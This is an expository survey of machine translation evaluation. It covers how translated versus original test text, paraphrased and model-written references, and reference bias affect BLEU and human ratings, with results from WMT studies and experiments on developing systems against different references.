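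Toral and colleagues attribute this to simpler input, since the Chinese-original half had 13% more distinct words for the same length of text. But bad translation may also have played a part. In the English-original half, the "human translation" had gone from English into Chinese and back, and most of the Chinese versions contained grammatical errors or wrongly translated names. Toral and colleagues suspect that inexperienced translators, or people lightly correcting machine output, produced them. So the machine may have compared well on that half partly because the human translation was poor. The study had only five evaluators and one language direction, so it can't establish how much each explanation contributed.

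### Human ratings in 17 translation directions

Zhang and Toral then looked for the same effect in the official human ratings from WMT's 2016 to 2018 news tests, which covered 17 translation directions. For the best system in each direction, they compared its score on the whole test set with its scores on the source-original and target-original halves. Source-original text lowered the score in every case, and target-original text raised it in all but one, where it made no difference. The size of the effect varied widely. For English to Turkish in 2017, the best system scored 53.4 overall, 13.4 points less on source-original text and 11.8 more on target-original text. For Russian to English in 2018, the halves differed by about 0.1.

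The effect was larger where the best system was weaker (a correlation of −0.84), while the similarity of the two languages made little difference. But part of that correlation comes from how it was calculated. Zhang and Toral correlated the source-original score with the gap between it and the overall score, so anything that lowered the source-original score also widened the gap.

Some rankings changed too. Among the 14 Chinese-to-English systems of 2018, one from the University of Maryland (UMD) came ninth on source-original text and first on target-original text, while an anonymous online system fell from second to tenth. But the top ten on each half were statistically tied, and most of the changes in other translation directions were also between statistically tied systems.

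The halves contain different articles, so some of these differences could come from their content. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, controlled for this by having professionals translate the references of source-original sentences back into the source language. This gave them a natural and a translated version of the same input, and BLEU was 6 to 12 points higher with the translated version. That gain probably overstates the effect, because the translated inputs were made from the same references that BLEU compared the outputs with. But human ratings also rose, so translated input does seem to be easier to translate.

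### How large a parity test must be

Graham and colleagues also found that the evaluation behind Microsoft's parity claim covered only 181 distinct sentences. Microsoft had reported at least 1,827 ratings per system, but these included quality-control items and many ratings of the same translations. Of the 181 sentences, 92 were originally written in Chinese. The human translation scored highest on those 92, and Microsoft's systems scored higher only on the other 89.

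A small sample matters more than usual here because Microsoft defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference, so a weak test is likely to find parity even when there is a real difference. *Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Suppose a human translation scores below a machine translation 47% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. Graham and colleagues calculated that the test WMT uses would detect this difference 81% of the time with 1,485 distinct sentences, 30% with 385 and 8% with 55.

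Graham and colleagues repeated the evaluation with about 900 distinct Chinese-original segments per system, shown in document order. The human translation averaged 80.3 out of 100 and Microsoft's best system 76.5, a significant difference. When raters scored whole documents, the human translation led by 78.9 to 76.0, but the lead was not significant with only a little over 100 documents per system. They stress that this result concerns one system and does not show whether others could reach parity.

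They advise leaving target-original text out of test sets altogether. Human rankings of systems were mostly similar on the source-original and target-original halves, with a correlation of 0.70 in one of the worst cases. For BLEU, the correlation fell as low as 0.11. The mix of the two kinds of text therefore matters more to a developer who relies on BLEU than to one who relies on human raters.

### Back-translation gets two verdicts

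*Back-translation* is a way to train a translation system on natural text in the target language. For example, a developer has a machine translate German news into English, then trains an English-to-German system on the resulting pairs. The system learns to write natural German from machine-made English input.

By 2019 there was some doubt about whether back-translation worked. Systems that relied on it gained BLEU mostly on target-original text, where the inputs are translations, much like the inputs they had trained on. Edunov and colleagues compared systems trained with and without back-translation, and had professional translators rate the outputs against the source sentences. The table shows how much back-translation changed each score, with human scores in standard deviations.

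| Direction | BLEU, source-original | BLEU, target-original | Human, source-original | Human, target-original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | −1.4 | +7.6 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| German to English | −1.7 | +5.7 | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| English to Russian | +0.6 | +10.1 | +0.31 | +0.10 |
| Russian to English | −2.6 | +8.5 | +0.25 | +0.09 |

The professionals preferred back-translation on both source-original and target-original text. In all four directions, back-translation improved their ratings more on source-original text, where BLEU mostly fell. Familiar input doesn't explain the result either, because switching from natural to translated input helped both kinds of system about equally.

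To find what BLEU failed to measure, Edunov and colleagues trained a separate language model on each system's German output. They then measured each model's perplexity, which is lower when a text is more like the model's training data. On translated German references, perplexity was 37.2 for the system without back-translation and 36.8 for the system with it. On natural German, the figures were 82.2 and 57.4. The back-translation system's output was therefore much closer to natural German but hardly closer to the references in the source-original half, so it could gain little in BLEU there. BERTScore and three other metrics did no better than BLEU.

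Facebook's English-to-German system at WMT in 2018, which relied heavily on back-translation, ranked tenth of 16 systems by BLEU on source-original text and first on target-original text. Human judges ranked it first.

Bogoychev and Sennrich added the opposite method, forward translation, which trains the system to imitate machine translations of natural source text. The table shows their French-to-English BLEU scores on the 2012 test set and fluency ratings out of 5 from a sample covering 2008 to 2013.

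| Training data | BLEU, source-original | BLEU, target-original | Fluency, source-original | Fluency, target-original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations only | 37.3 | 34.5 | 3.87 | 3.96 |
| With back-translation | 34.6 | 39.0 | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| With forward translation | 38.3 | 33.0 | 3.60 | 3.70 |

On source-original text, forward translation had the highest BLEU score but the lowest fluency ratings. Its adequacy ratings there were no better than those of the other systems, so there is no sign that it traded fluency for accuracy. This is the failure one would expect from a score that rewards reference style, although the four raters agreed only weakly about fluency.

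Topic may matter as well as style. French news covers subjects that English news mostly ignores, such as Quebec's local elections, and back-translation trains a system on the topics of the target language. To separate topic from style, Bogoychev and Sennrich took English news that people had translated into French and machine-translated it back into English. The text kept its English topics but had the style of a translation. A language model trained on natural English predicted this text about as well as one trained on English machine-translated from French, with perplexities of 98.0 and 99.7. Bogoychev and Sennrich conclude that topic and style both matter and roughly cancel out in this test.

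### The direction of the training data

None of these comparisons accounts for the direction in which the training data was translated. Ni, Jin and colleagues (2022) tested its effect on speeches from the European Parliament in *Original or Translated?* (not the similarly titled paper on predicting quality). They kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the share that was source-original.

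For German to English, raising the share of source-original training data from 0% to 100% increased BLEU on source-original test text from 24.7 to 31.3 and cut it on target-original test text from 35.9 to 27.1. Other language pairs showed the same pattern. So a system gets a higher BLEU score on test text that people translated in the same direction as its training data, and with enough source-original training data, target-original text no longer scores higher than source-original text.

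Ni and colleagues measured only BLEU, so their result doesn't overturn the findings about human ratings. A system trained on source-original pairs learns to write like a translator, which raises its BLEU score when the reference is a translation, whether or not readers like the output. The experiment does show that a gap in BLEU between the halves can come from the training data as well as from the difficulty of the input.

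Extra machine-translated data also helped more on the half of the test set whose translation direction it matched. For German to English, back-translation added 3.7 BLEU on target-original news and 2.0 on source-original news, while forward translation added 1.3 and 2.3 respectively.

Ni and colleagues also asked whether training data should be translated in the same direction as the task when the test set is half source-original and half target-original. Source-original and target-original speeches differ in length and content, so the researchers matched similar sentences from the two before training. In nine of ten tasks, using source-original data changed the score by an estimated −3.6 to +5.8 BLEU. In the tenth, Spanish to English, the estimate was +12.3. It is hard to draw a general rule from these results because the effects go in both directions and the difference is unexplained. The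 training sets were also small, with at most about 250,000 sentence pairs.

### Natural inputs still have translated references

Graham and colleagues advise dropping target-original text. This removes the artificially easy inputs, but it also removes the only natural references. Every remaining reference is a translation, so an overlap metric favours translators' habits throughout the test.

Human raters who judge translations against the source avoid this problem. Raters who see only the reference might not, and that is all WMT's raters saw in the data Zhang and Toral used. When Edunov and colleagues tried both methods on their English-German systems, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.90. That is reassuring, but with so few systems the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.98.

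No choice of sentences solves the problem for automatic metrics, because in ordinary parallel text at least one side is a translation. Evaluators can reword the references or do without them, although Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that references still help. As an easier addition, Edunov and colleagues suggest using a language model's perplexity to choose between systems with similar BLEU scores. The language model must not have been trained on any system's training text, or it would favour that system.

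WMT's organisers agreed with Graham and colleagues. From 2019 their news test sets used only source-original text, and the 2025 test still did. For that test, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*) chose recent texts written in the source language, commissioned new translations and, where they had enough material, kept the hardest documents. They relied on professional annotators for the final results. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic scores in all but one language pair but did considerably worse with the annotators. The human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs that people evaluated, so even a new professional translation can no longer be safely treated as an upper limit on quality.

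In *WMT26 General MT shared task*, Kocmi (2026) announced that the organisers planned to stop using automatic metrics to choose which systems people would evaluate. Instead, people would evaluate every system under a new protocol that compares translations with each other.

### Reporting the two halves

For human evaluation, WMT's practice seems right, since systems in use mostly receive natural text. For automatic scores, there is a good case for keeping both halves and reporting them separately, as both Edunov et al. and Ni et al. recommend. The target-original half has easier inputs, but only it has natural references.

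A developer would label each test document with its original language, set aside those translated from a third language, and do the same for as much of the training data as possible. The developer would then compute every score separately on each half of the test set and compare systems within a half, because the halves contain different sentences and their raw scores are not comparable.

An average over the whole test set can hide opposite effects on its two halves. On Bogoychev and Sennrich's 2012 test set, back-translation added 1.0 BLEU overall, but it gained 4.5 on one half and lost 2.7 on the other.

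A gain on only one half may reflect something other than quality. If BLEU rises only on source-original text, the system may have picked up translators' habits, as it did with forward translation. If BLEU rises only on target-original text, the output may have become more natural, or the system may simply have adapted to translated input or to the topics of the target language's news. Automatic scores can't distinguish these explanations. That requires bilingual raters to compare the old and new systems on source-original text, without seeing the reference, using enough distinct sentences to detect a difference large enough to matter.

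## Rewriting references to remove translation habits

Freitag and colleagues had linguists reword the translated references in a source-original test so that the text on both sides would be natural. They used WMT's 2019 English-to-German news test, which had 1,997 sentences and 22 competing systems with human ratings.

### The paraphrasing procedure

In a pilot, linguists paraphrased 100 of the German references. They made only small changes, and the automatic scores barely moved. Freitag and colleagues then asked them to paraphrase each sentence "as much as possible" and set out four steps:

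1. Read the sentence several times to understand it fully.
2. Note down the key concepts.
3. Write a new version without looking at the original.
4. Compare the two and adjust any phrases that are still too similar.

The instructions also suggested starting at a different point, using as many synonyms as possible and changing the sentence structure. The third step probably matters most, because people tend to edit a sentence they can see, and working from notes makes them write a new one.

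One of the English sources was the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle".

| Version | German | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reference | Die Glocken von St. Martin verstummen, da Kirchen in Harlem Probleme haben. | The bells of St. Martin fall silent, because churches in Harlem have problems. |
| First paraphrase | Die Probleme in Harlems Kirchen lassen die Glocken von St. Martin verstummen. | The problems in Harlem's churches make the bells of St. Martin fall silent. |
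| Second paraphrase | Die Kirchen in Harlem kämpfen mit Problemen, und so läuten die Glocken von St. Martin nicht mehr. | The churches in Harlem are struggling with problems, and so the bells of St. Martin no longer ring. |

The standard reference follows the English clause by clause, while both paraphrases start with the churches' problems. The English "as" could mean "while" or "because", but both paraphrases keep the translator's choice of "because". Rewording a reference changes its style but keeps the translator's interpretation, including any mistakes.

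Freitag and colleagues also commissioned a second ordinary translation from ten professionals, who could not use translation software or copy and paste. The team matched German words with their English counterparts and measured how far apart their positions in the sentence were. The average distance was 5.17 for the standard reference, 5.27 for the second translation and 6.43 for the paraphrase of the standard reference. So the second translation followed the English word order almost as closely as the standard reference did.

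### Effect on system rankings

The team compared rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. BLEU's correlation with the human ranking was 0.72 using the standard reference and 0.79 using its paraphrase. The 22 systems form 231 pairs, so the paraphrase put about eight more pairs in the same order as the human ranking. Paraphrasing the second translation raised the correlation only from 0.76 to 0.77.

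The improvement was clearer among the seven best systems.

| System | Human score | BLEU, standard reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.347 | 43.6 | 15.1 |
| Microsoft, first system | 0.311 | 44.8 | 14.9 |
| Microsoft, second system | 0.296 | 44.8 | 14.9 |
| Microsoft Research Asia | 0.214 | 46.0 | 14.2 |
| Cambridge | 0.213 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| Northeastern University (China) | 0.208 | 44.6 | 14.0 |
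| MLLP (Valencia) | 0.189 | 42.4 | 13.3 |

With the standard reference, BLEU ranked 12 of the 21 pairs of systems correctly, ranked 8 incorrectly and tied one. With the paraphrased reference, it ranked 19 correctly and tied two, and Facebook's system rose from sixth to first. Some of those pairs are weak evidence, because the human scores for Microsoft Research Asia, Cambridge and Northeastern are almost identical.

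Freitag and colleagues repeated the comparison over all 22 systems with other metrics. They also had raters score the adequacy of both ordinary translations of each sentence, then built a composite reference from the higher-rated ones.

| Metric | Standard reference | Paraphrased reference | Higher-rated of two translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| chrF | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
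| METEOR | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| BERTScore | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| TER | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

YiSi-1 compares word vectors, as BERTScore does. TER, the only metric that did not improve, counts the edits needed to turn an output into the reference. Its correlation fell to 0.67 when the reference was a composite made from two paraphrases, probably because turning any output into a heavily reworded sentence takes so many edits that the count is a poor measure of quality.

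Choosing the more adequate of two ordinary translations (last column) helped about as much as paraphrasing, even though both translations were in the usual translated style. BLEU with these references also put 18 of the 21 pairs of top systems in the right order. Part of the standard reference's problem was therefore probably inaccuracy rather than style.

### Three systems in the wrong order

A smaller experiment distinguishes better between the two explanations. Freitag and colleagues compared a system trained only on human translations with two systems that also used natural German text. One added automatic post-editing, in which a second model rewrites the output to sound more natural, and the other used back-translation.

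| Score | Human translations only | With post-editing | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human adequacy rating | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, standard reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, higher-rated of two translations | 35.0 | 32.1 | 34.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

With the standard reference, the system that people rated lowest scored highest, 4.8 points ahead of the post-editing system and 1.5 ahead of the back-translation system. The composite reference was more accurate but still gave the wrong order, so inaccuracy doesn't explain the error. The paraphrased reference gave the right order.

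This is good evidence that paraphrasing removed a large false penalty on natural output, but weaker evidence that the paraphrase can rank close systems correctly. The gaps are only 0.2 points, and three systems would fall into the right order by luck one time in six. A composite of two paraphrases also gave the right order, but it reused many of the same sentences.

### Which word sequences match

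Freitag and colleagues listed the four-token sequences in the output of Facebook's system that most often matched the reference, counting punctuation marks as tokens. With the standard reference, the top three were ", sagte er." (", he said.") with 28 matches, the same phrase after a closing quotation mark with 14, and "fügte hinzu, dass" ("added that") with 8. English news sentences often end in "he said", so a system and a translator who both keep the English order will produce the same German words. A match on these phrases gives almost no information about whether the rest of the sentence is right.

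With the paraphrased reference, the top matches were "Wheeling, West Virginia", "von Christine Blasey Ford" ("from Christine Blasey Ford") and "Erdbeben der Stärke 7,5" ("7.5 magnitude earthquake"), with three each. When a linguist rewords a reference, mostly names and figures stay the same.

The remaining matches therefore depend more on content, but there are far fewer of them, so BLEU falls from about 44 to about 15. A system that mistranslated one recurring name could lose a noticeable share of its longest matches.

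### More references and more accurate references

BLEU can use several references at once, counting a word sequence as matched if it appears in any of them. Freitag and colleagues found that this didn't help. With both ordinary translations, the correlation was 0.75, between the 0.72 and 0.76 for each alone. With both paraphrases it was 0.79, no higher than with the better paraphrase alone, and with all four references it was 0.75.

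When two translators share the same habits, using both of their translations as references gives a system two chances to score BLEU matches for copying those habits. Adding a paraphrase doesn't remove matches with an ordinary translation, and most of the sequences that matched the paraphrases also matched the ordinary translations. The paraphrase has to replace the original reference to remove the reward for translators' habits.

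A more accurate reference was not always more useful either. Raters gave the standard reference 85.3 out of 100 for adequacy and its paraphrase 81.8, yet BLEU ranked systems better with the paraphrase. A third composite, made from the highest-rated of the four versions of each sentence, scored 95.3, but the post-editing system still ranked last of the three against it.

A flaw in the reference affects the ranking more when it doesn't affect all systems alike. For example, a reference that follows English word order benefits only the systems that do the same. A paraphrase that drops a detail changes the order little, because every system that translated the detail correctly loses a similar number of matches.

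### Lost meaning, cost and narrow evidence

The paraphrase may have been rated lower for adequacy partly because it lost some meaning. Freitag and colleagues suspect that it was also harder to check because its structure differs from the source, but they did not test this. Their raters scored the two more natural systems higher than the system trained only on human translations, which suggests they had no strong preference for literal text. That result may not apply to the paraphrase, which was written to be as different as possible and so departs much further from the source than ordinary machine output does.

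The evidence also comes from only one language pair, English to German. For the 2018 test, linguists paraphrased the references in the source-original half, and BLEU's correlation with human rankings rose from 0.75 to 0.91. For 2020, WMT gave an example with 14 systems. BLEU ranked nine of them above a human translation when it used an ordinary reference, but ranked both available human translations above all 14 when it used a paraphrased one. The paraphrase may have started from one of those two translations, which would have given that translation an advantage.

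Every new test set needs new paraphrases. Freitag and colleagues recommend a single paraphrased reference, because combining two based on ratings costs more than twice as much and worked only slightly better with embedding-based metrics.

### Automatic paraphrases

Paraphrases are much cheaper to produce by machine than by hand. Bawden, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing*, added up to 20 machine-written paraphrases to each English reference in WMT's 2019 tests. Five paraphrases raised BLEU's correlation with human ratings of systems by about 0.02 on average, and adding more brought no further improvement. The largest gain for any language pair was 0.067, and the correlation fell slightly for a few pairs. The best metric for each language pair had a correlation 0.079 higher than BLEU's on average.

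The most varied set of automatic paraphrases, produced by random sampling, gave a larger average gain than the more faithful sets, even though it had the lowest adequacy rating, 85.0 out of 100. In one example, sampling replaced a statement that it was unclear what had provoked Lindsay Lohan's strange actions with the question "What made Lindsay Lohan act so weird?"

Bawden and colleagues also had two people paraphrase 500 sentences, making the paraphrases as different from each other as possible. When BLEU was used to compare translations of single sentences, adding these paraphrases as extra references corrected 8.3% of its judgements and made another 6.5% wrong. More references create more matches for both good and bad translations.

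All these experiments kept the original reference alongside the paraphrases, so literal outputs kept all their matches. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether an automatic paraphrase could replace the original. A follow-up, *ParBLEU* (Bawden, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), tested up to 100 paraphrases in several languages with three metrics. The gains were still inconsistent, although sentence-level scores improved for all three metrics, particularly for translation into English.

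### Reference bias in human raters

People who compare a translation with a reference instead of the source may also favour wording that resembles the reference. In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, Fomicheva and Specia (2016) gave the same 100 Chinese-to-English machine translations to four groups of five raters and showed each group a different professional reference. The groups' average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.74 out of 5.

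One output was "But all this is beyond the control of you." Raters given the reference "But all this is beyond your control" scored it 3.4 on average, while those given "But you can't choose that" scored it 2.8. The sentences were not typical, because Fomicheva and Specia chose those where the output's similarity to the four references varied most.

*Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Ma, Graham and colleagues, 2017) found statistical errors in the study. The study's main evidence was that raters agreed more when they shared a reference, but the difference was no longer significant after correction. The paper also noted that raters within one group differed by up to 0.97, more than the 0.76 between the highest and lowest group averages.

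That second objection is weaker, because an average of five raters should vary much less than a single rater. A rough calculation from the reported ranges suggests that the highest and lowest of four such averages would usually differ by only about 0.3 by chance. The difference between the groups still looks real, though mistakes in the references could explain part of it.

Ma and colleagues then ran a more direct test. Some crowd workers rated the same 100 translations, plus 70 from English to Spanish, against an ordinary reference. Others rated them against a version of the machine output that translators had corrected without seeing the reference. Because the translators left acceptable wording alone, raters using the corrected version had little reason to penalise harmless differences. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.89 for Chinese to English and 0.85 for English to Spanish. BLEU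 with the ordinary reference correlated with the ratings against the corrected version at only 0.40 and 0.59.

Ma and colleagues found no significant evidence of bias. One of the two clearest exceptions came from a mistake in the reference, and the other from the phrase "a straightforward man", which the reference translated as "sincere" and the machine as "simple". So human raters seem to depend far less on the reference's wording than BLEU does. But a bias too small to show up among translations of widely varying quality could still determine which of two strong systems scores higher.

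That may have happened in 2019, when WMT's raters judged Facebook's German-to-English system and a human translation against a reference, which was a second human translation, and found the two on a par. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, used BLEU to measure how similar each was to the reference. The machine translation scored 35.9 and the human translation 21.9.

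Toral then had evaluators rank translations of 317 sentences against the German source. Two professional translators preferred the human translation to the machine's, one by 46% to 34% and the other by 57% to 35%, with ties making up the rest. Both also preferred the human translation to the reference. Toral concludes that reference bias seems to have played a role, and advises against reference-based human evaluation. But the new evaluation also provided more context and used professional translators. A third evaluator, who was not a translator, strongly preferred the machine's version, so the choice of raters may explain some of the change.

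### References written by models

Human references had begun to fall behind the best machine translations even before WMT's 2025 test. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, checked how WMT's annotators had rated the references alongside machine translations. The human reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024.

WMT (2026) announced that any references for its 2026 metrics task would be machine translations, either post-edited by people or selected and reviewed by software. Post-editors have little reason to change acceptable wording, so the post-edited text probably keeps much of the machine's style.

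*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) presents model-written references for that year's translation test, which had no human references for ten of its language pairs. Seven models translated each document, most of them with several prompts. Reference-free metrics scored the results, and a program kept one translation per document. The first selection method chose about 145 translations in the wrong language, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. A penalty based on language identification fixed this.

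Some segments also had a human translation written from scratch. On those segments, chrF rankings of 30 systems had a correlation with human rankings of 0.83 using the model-written references and 0.82 using the human ones. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of the references, had the highest chrF score, while human raters placed it eighth. Scoring against these references apparently favoured GPT-5.5's habits instead of translators' habits. Kanojia and colleagues recorded which model wrote each reference, so developers can exclude documents where a system would be compared with its own translation.

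### Learned metrics

The wording of the reference can still affect metrics based on word vectors. In the 2018 test, paraphrasing the references raised BERTScore's correlation with human rankings from 0.80 to 0.90 and YiSi-1's from 0.82 to 0.91.

Evidence on newer metrics is less direct. Kim and colleagues damaged references in seven ways and measured how the score of an unchanged output moved. They left out style because you can't tell from the source whether a style is wrong. But one test replaced the reference with a translation into a third language, which keeps the meaning and changes almost every word. chrF fell by 40 points out of 100. MetricX-24 got worse by only 0.78 on its 25-point scale, compared with 7.11 when the replacement was a neighbouring sentence in the right language.

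Kim and colleagues count the small change in MetricX's score as a failure, since a reference in the wrong language should have affected it more. The small change is mildly reassuring about reference style, because it suggests that the metric depends much more on the reference's meaning than on its exact words. xCOMET's score changed more, falling by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.46 when the neighbouring sentence was used as the reference.

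Their most striking result needs more caution. When they swapped names in the references, chrF rose by an average of 43 points. Changing a name should hardly make the rest of a sentence match the output better, so the altered references probably differed from the originals in other ways.

They also looked at mistakes that human translators had actually made. From English-to-German segments with two human translations, they took those where one translation was free of errors and scored it using the other as the reference. xCOMET's average score was 0.961 when the reference was also free of errors and 0.910 when it wasn't. But the average for COMETKiwi, which doesn't use a reference, also fell on the same segments, from 0.963 to 0.895. The flawed references therefore seem to belong to harder sentences, so xCOMET's lower average doesn't show that errors in the references affected its scores.

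None of this directly tests whether xCOMET or MetricX still favours translators' habits. A more direct test would repeat the three-system comparison with these metrics, using both standard and paraphrased references.

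## What translation systems learn from reference style

When developers use a biased score to choose a system's design, the system's translations can acquire the same bias. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* by developing an English-to-German system twice from the same components. They chose one design by its BLEU score against standard references and the other by its score against paraphrased references.

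### The same system, developed twice

They started from Facebook's design, which had won at WMT in 2019, and repeated its main steps:

1. Data cleaning: a filtering model scored 38 million sentence pairs, and the team kept the best 70%.
2. Back-translation: the team used up to 264 million sentences of German news.
3. Fine-tuning: the model trained further on 330,000 sentence pairs from older WMT test sets and a clean collection of news commentary.
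4. Ensembling: four models translated together.
5. Reranking: the system listed its 50 best translations of each sentence and picked one by a weighted sum of scores from 21 translation models and two language models.

The team made every decision using the 2018 test set and saved the 2019 set for the final comparison. For the first system, they kept a step if it raised BLEU with standard references on the whole 2018 set, half of which was target-original. For the second, they kept a step if it raised BLEU with paraphrased references on the source-original half. The last column of the table gives scores on target-original text, where the references are natural German.

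| Step | 2018, standard (whole set) | 2018, paraphrased | 2019, standard | 2019, paraphrased | 2019, natural German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel text only | 46.0 | 12.8 | 40.9 | 12.1 | 34.9 |
| + data cleaning | 46.1 | 13.4 | 42.3 | 12.6 | 35.6 |
| + back-translation | 47.2 | 13.6 | 39.4 | 13.1 | 43.1 |
| + fine-tuning | 47.7 | 13.8 | 41.1 | 13.6 | 41.3 |
| + ensemble of four | 49.8 | 13.7 | 43.6 | 13.3 | 42.1 |
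| Ensemble, reranked for standard references | 50.7 | 13.8 | 45.0 | 13.4 | 41.2 |
| Fine-tuned model, reranked for paraphrased references | 47.1 | 14.7 | 39.8 | 13.7 | 44.0 |

Data cleaning and fine-tuning raised both scores, so both systems include them. On the 2019 source-original text, back-translation lowered BLEU by 2.9 with standard references and raised it by 0.5 with paraphrased ones. The first system kept back-translation only because the 2018 set also contained target-original text, where it helped a great deal. A developer using only the source-original half of that set with standard references would have seen BLEU fall from 50.5 to 47.7 and dropped back-translation, although Edunov and colleagues' professional raters preferred systems that used it.

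The ensemble added 2.5 BLEU on the 2019 text with standard references and lost 0.3 with paraphrased ones. Freitag and colleagues suspect that an ensemble favours average wording because it promotes phrases all its members agree on. Another possible reason is that one of the four members was trained without back-translation and may have brought some of its more literal style back into the output. The decision was also close, since the ensemble lost only 0.1 on the 2018 paraphrases. Nobody rated the translations at this stage, so it isn't clear that the ensemble made them worse.

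Reranking increased the difference between the two systems the most. An algorithm called minimum error rate training searched for the weights that gave the highest BLEU score on the 2018 text. One of the two language models was trained on German news and the other on English news machine-translated into German, so the weights could favour either natural German or translationese. The paper reports the scores but not the weights. For the second system, reranking added 0.9 BLEU on the 2018 paraphrases but only 0.1 on the 2019 ones, which suggests that the weights partly fitted the sentences used to choose them.

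### What the linguists preferred

Twenty professional linguists then judged the two systems on 1,000 source-original sentences from 2019. Ten saw the English source and scored each translation from 0 to 6 for overall quality. The other ten saw only the two German versions and said which was more fluent. The table also includes BLEU scores against the second ordinary translation commissioned for the earlier paraphrasing study, and against its paraphrase.

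| Score | Developed on standard references | Developed on paraphrased references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, standard reference | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| BLEU, second ordinary translation | 36.7 | 34.4 |
| BLEU, paraphrase of standard reference | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| BLEU, paraphrase of second translation | 13.1 | 13.5 |
| Human quality rating (0 to 6) | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

A developer who trusted standard BLEU would have rejected the better system because it scored 5.2 points lower. On target-original text, though, standard BLEU scores matched the linguists' preference. The system developed on paraphrases scored 2.8 points higher there, even though its developers had used only source-original text to choose its steps and reranking weights.

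For example, the system developed on standard references translated "Tomorrow's a different beast" as *Morgen ist ein anderes Biest*, a word-for-word version that makes little sense in German. The other system wrote *Morgen ist alles anders* ("Tomorrow everything is different"). For "You have to tip your cap", the first system wrote *Sie müssen Ihre Kappe kippen*, which literally means "You have to tilt your cap", and the second used the German idiom *den Hut ziehen* ("to take off one's hat"). The first system's errors affect meaning as well as style, which may be why the quality ratings differed along with the fluency preferences.

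Freer translation also caused mistakes. For "Thirty-two percent supported such a run", the system developed on paraphrases chose *Ansturm*, which means a rush or an onslaught. The other system chose the literal *Lauf*, which Freitag and colleagues judge to be better. But the sentence seems to describe a poll about somebody running for office, which German usually calls a *Kandidatur*. If so, both systems got it wrong, but *Ansturm* is further off.

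The first system's lead in BLEU shrank from 5.2 points to 2.3 when its output was scored against a second translator's references. This suggests that some of the original lead depended on the standard reference itself, but if all of it had come from matching one translator's choices, it would probably have disappeared. The second system likewise stayed ahead on both sets of paraphrases. The developers had made all their choices on 2018 sentences, so neither system could have adapted to particular sentences in the 2019 references. Both seem to have learned a style of reference. Paraphrasing is a style too, and both sets of paraphrases followed the same instructions, so agreement between them doesn't prove that German readers would choose that wording.

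### What the comparison leaves open

The two final systems differ in more than the reference. One uses an ensemble and the other a single model, they have different reranking weights, and their developers used different parts of the 2018 test set. Since people rated only the final outputs, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from dropping the ensemble and how much from the new weights.

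The difference in development text probably doesn't explain the result. Half of the first system's development text had natural German references, which should have made its translations less literal. If that system had been developed on source-original text alone, standard BLEU would have favoured a design without back-translation, and the gap might well have been larger. Still, a cleaner experiment would have developed both systems on the same 1,500 sentences and changed only the references.

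The experiment also used BLEU only to choose which steps to keep and to set the reranking weights, not as a reinforcement learning reward for the translation models. BLEU could therefore only select among translations the models already produced, which makes the size of the effect more striking. But the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model trained on paraphrased BLEU for thousands of updates. With scores of around 13, most of the paraphrase's word sequences never match, so the reward could be noisy. The experiment also covers only English to German.

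### Early attempts to train on BLEU

Researchers had tried training directly on standard BLEU several years earlier, mainly because ordinary training doesn't optimise the score that people use to compare systems. In *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) sampled up to 100 translations of each source sentence, scored them with a sentence-level version of BLEU and shifted probability towards those with high scores. The reference was always among the candidates, so training also pushed the model towards it.

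For Chinese to English, training on BLEU raised the score by 5.2 to 7.2 points on five test sets. Two evaluators compared 100 translations without knowing which system had produced them. One preferred the BLEU-trained system in 54% of cases and the ordinary one in 22%, and the other preferred them in 53% and 25%. So training on BLEU can clearly produce better translations, though the starting system had a lot of room to improve. In one example, it turned two Senate foreign policy assistants into "a chinese foreign office assistant policy assistant", and training on BLEU fixed the mistake.

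Google tried something similar with a much stronger system. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a reward called GLEU, which compares sequences of one to four words in the output and the reference. The score is the smaller of two shares, the share of the output's sequences that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output. Google first trained its models in the ordinary way, then continued with a mixture of ordinary training and this reward.

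For an ensemble of eight English-to-French models, reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16. Bilingual raters scored 500 examples from 0 to 6, and the average went from 4.46 to 4.44. Human translations scored 4.82, so there was still room to improve. The paper gives three possible explanations: the sample was small, the BLEU gain may have been too small for people to notice, and BLEU may not match what raters consider good. Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data because it wasn't clear that it improved anything except BLEU.

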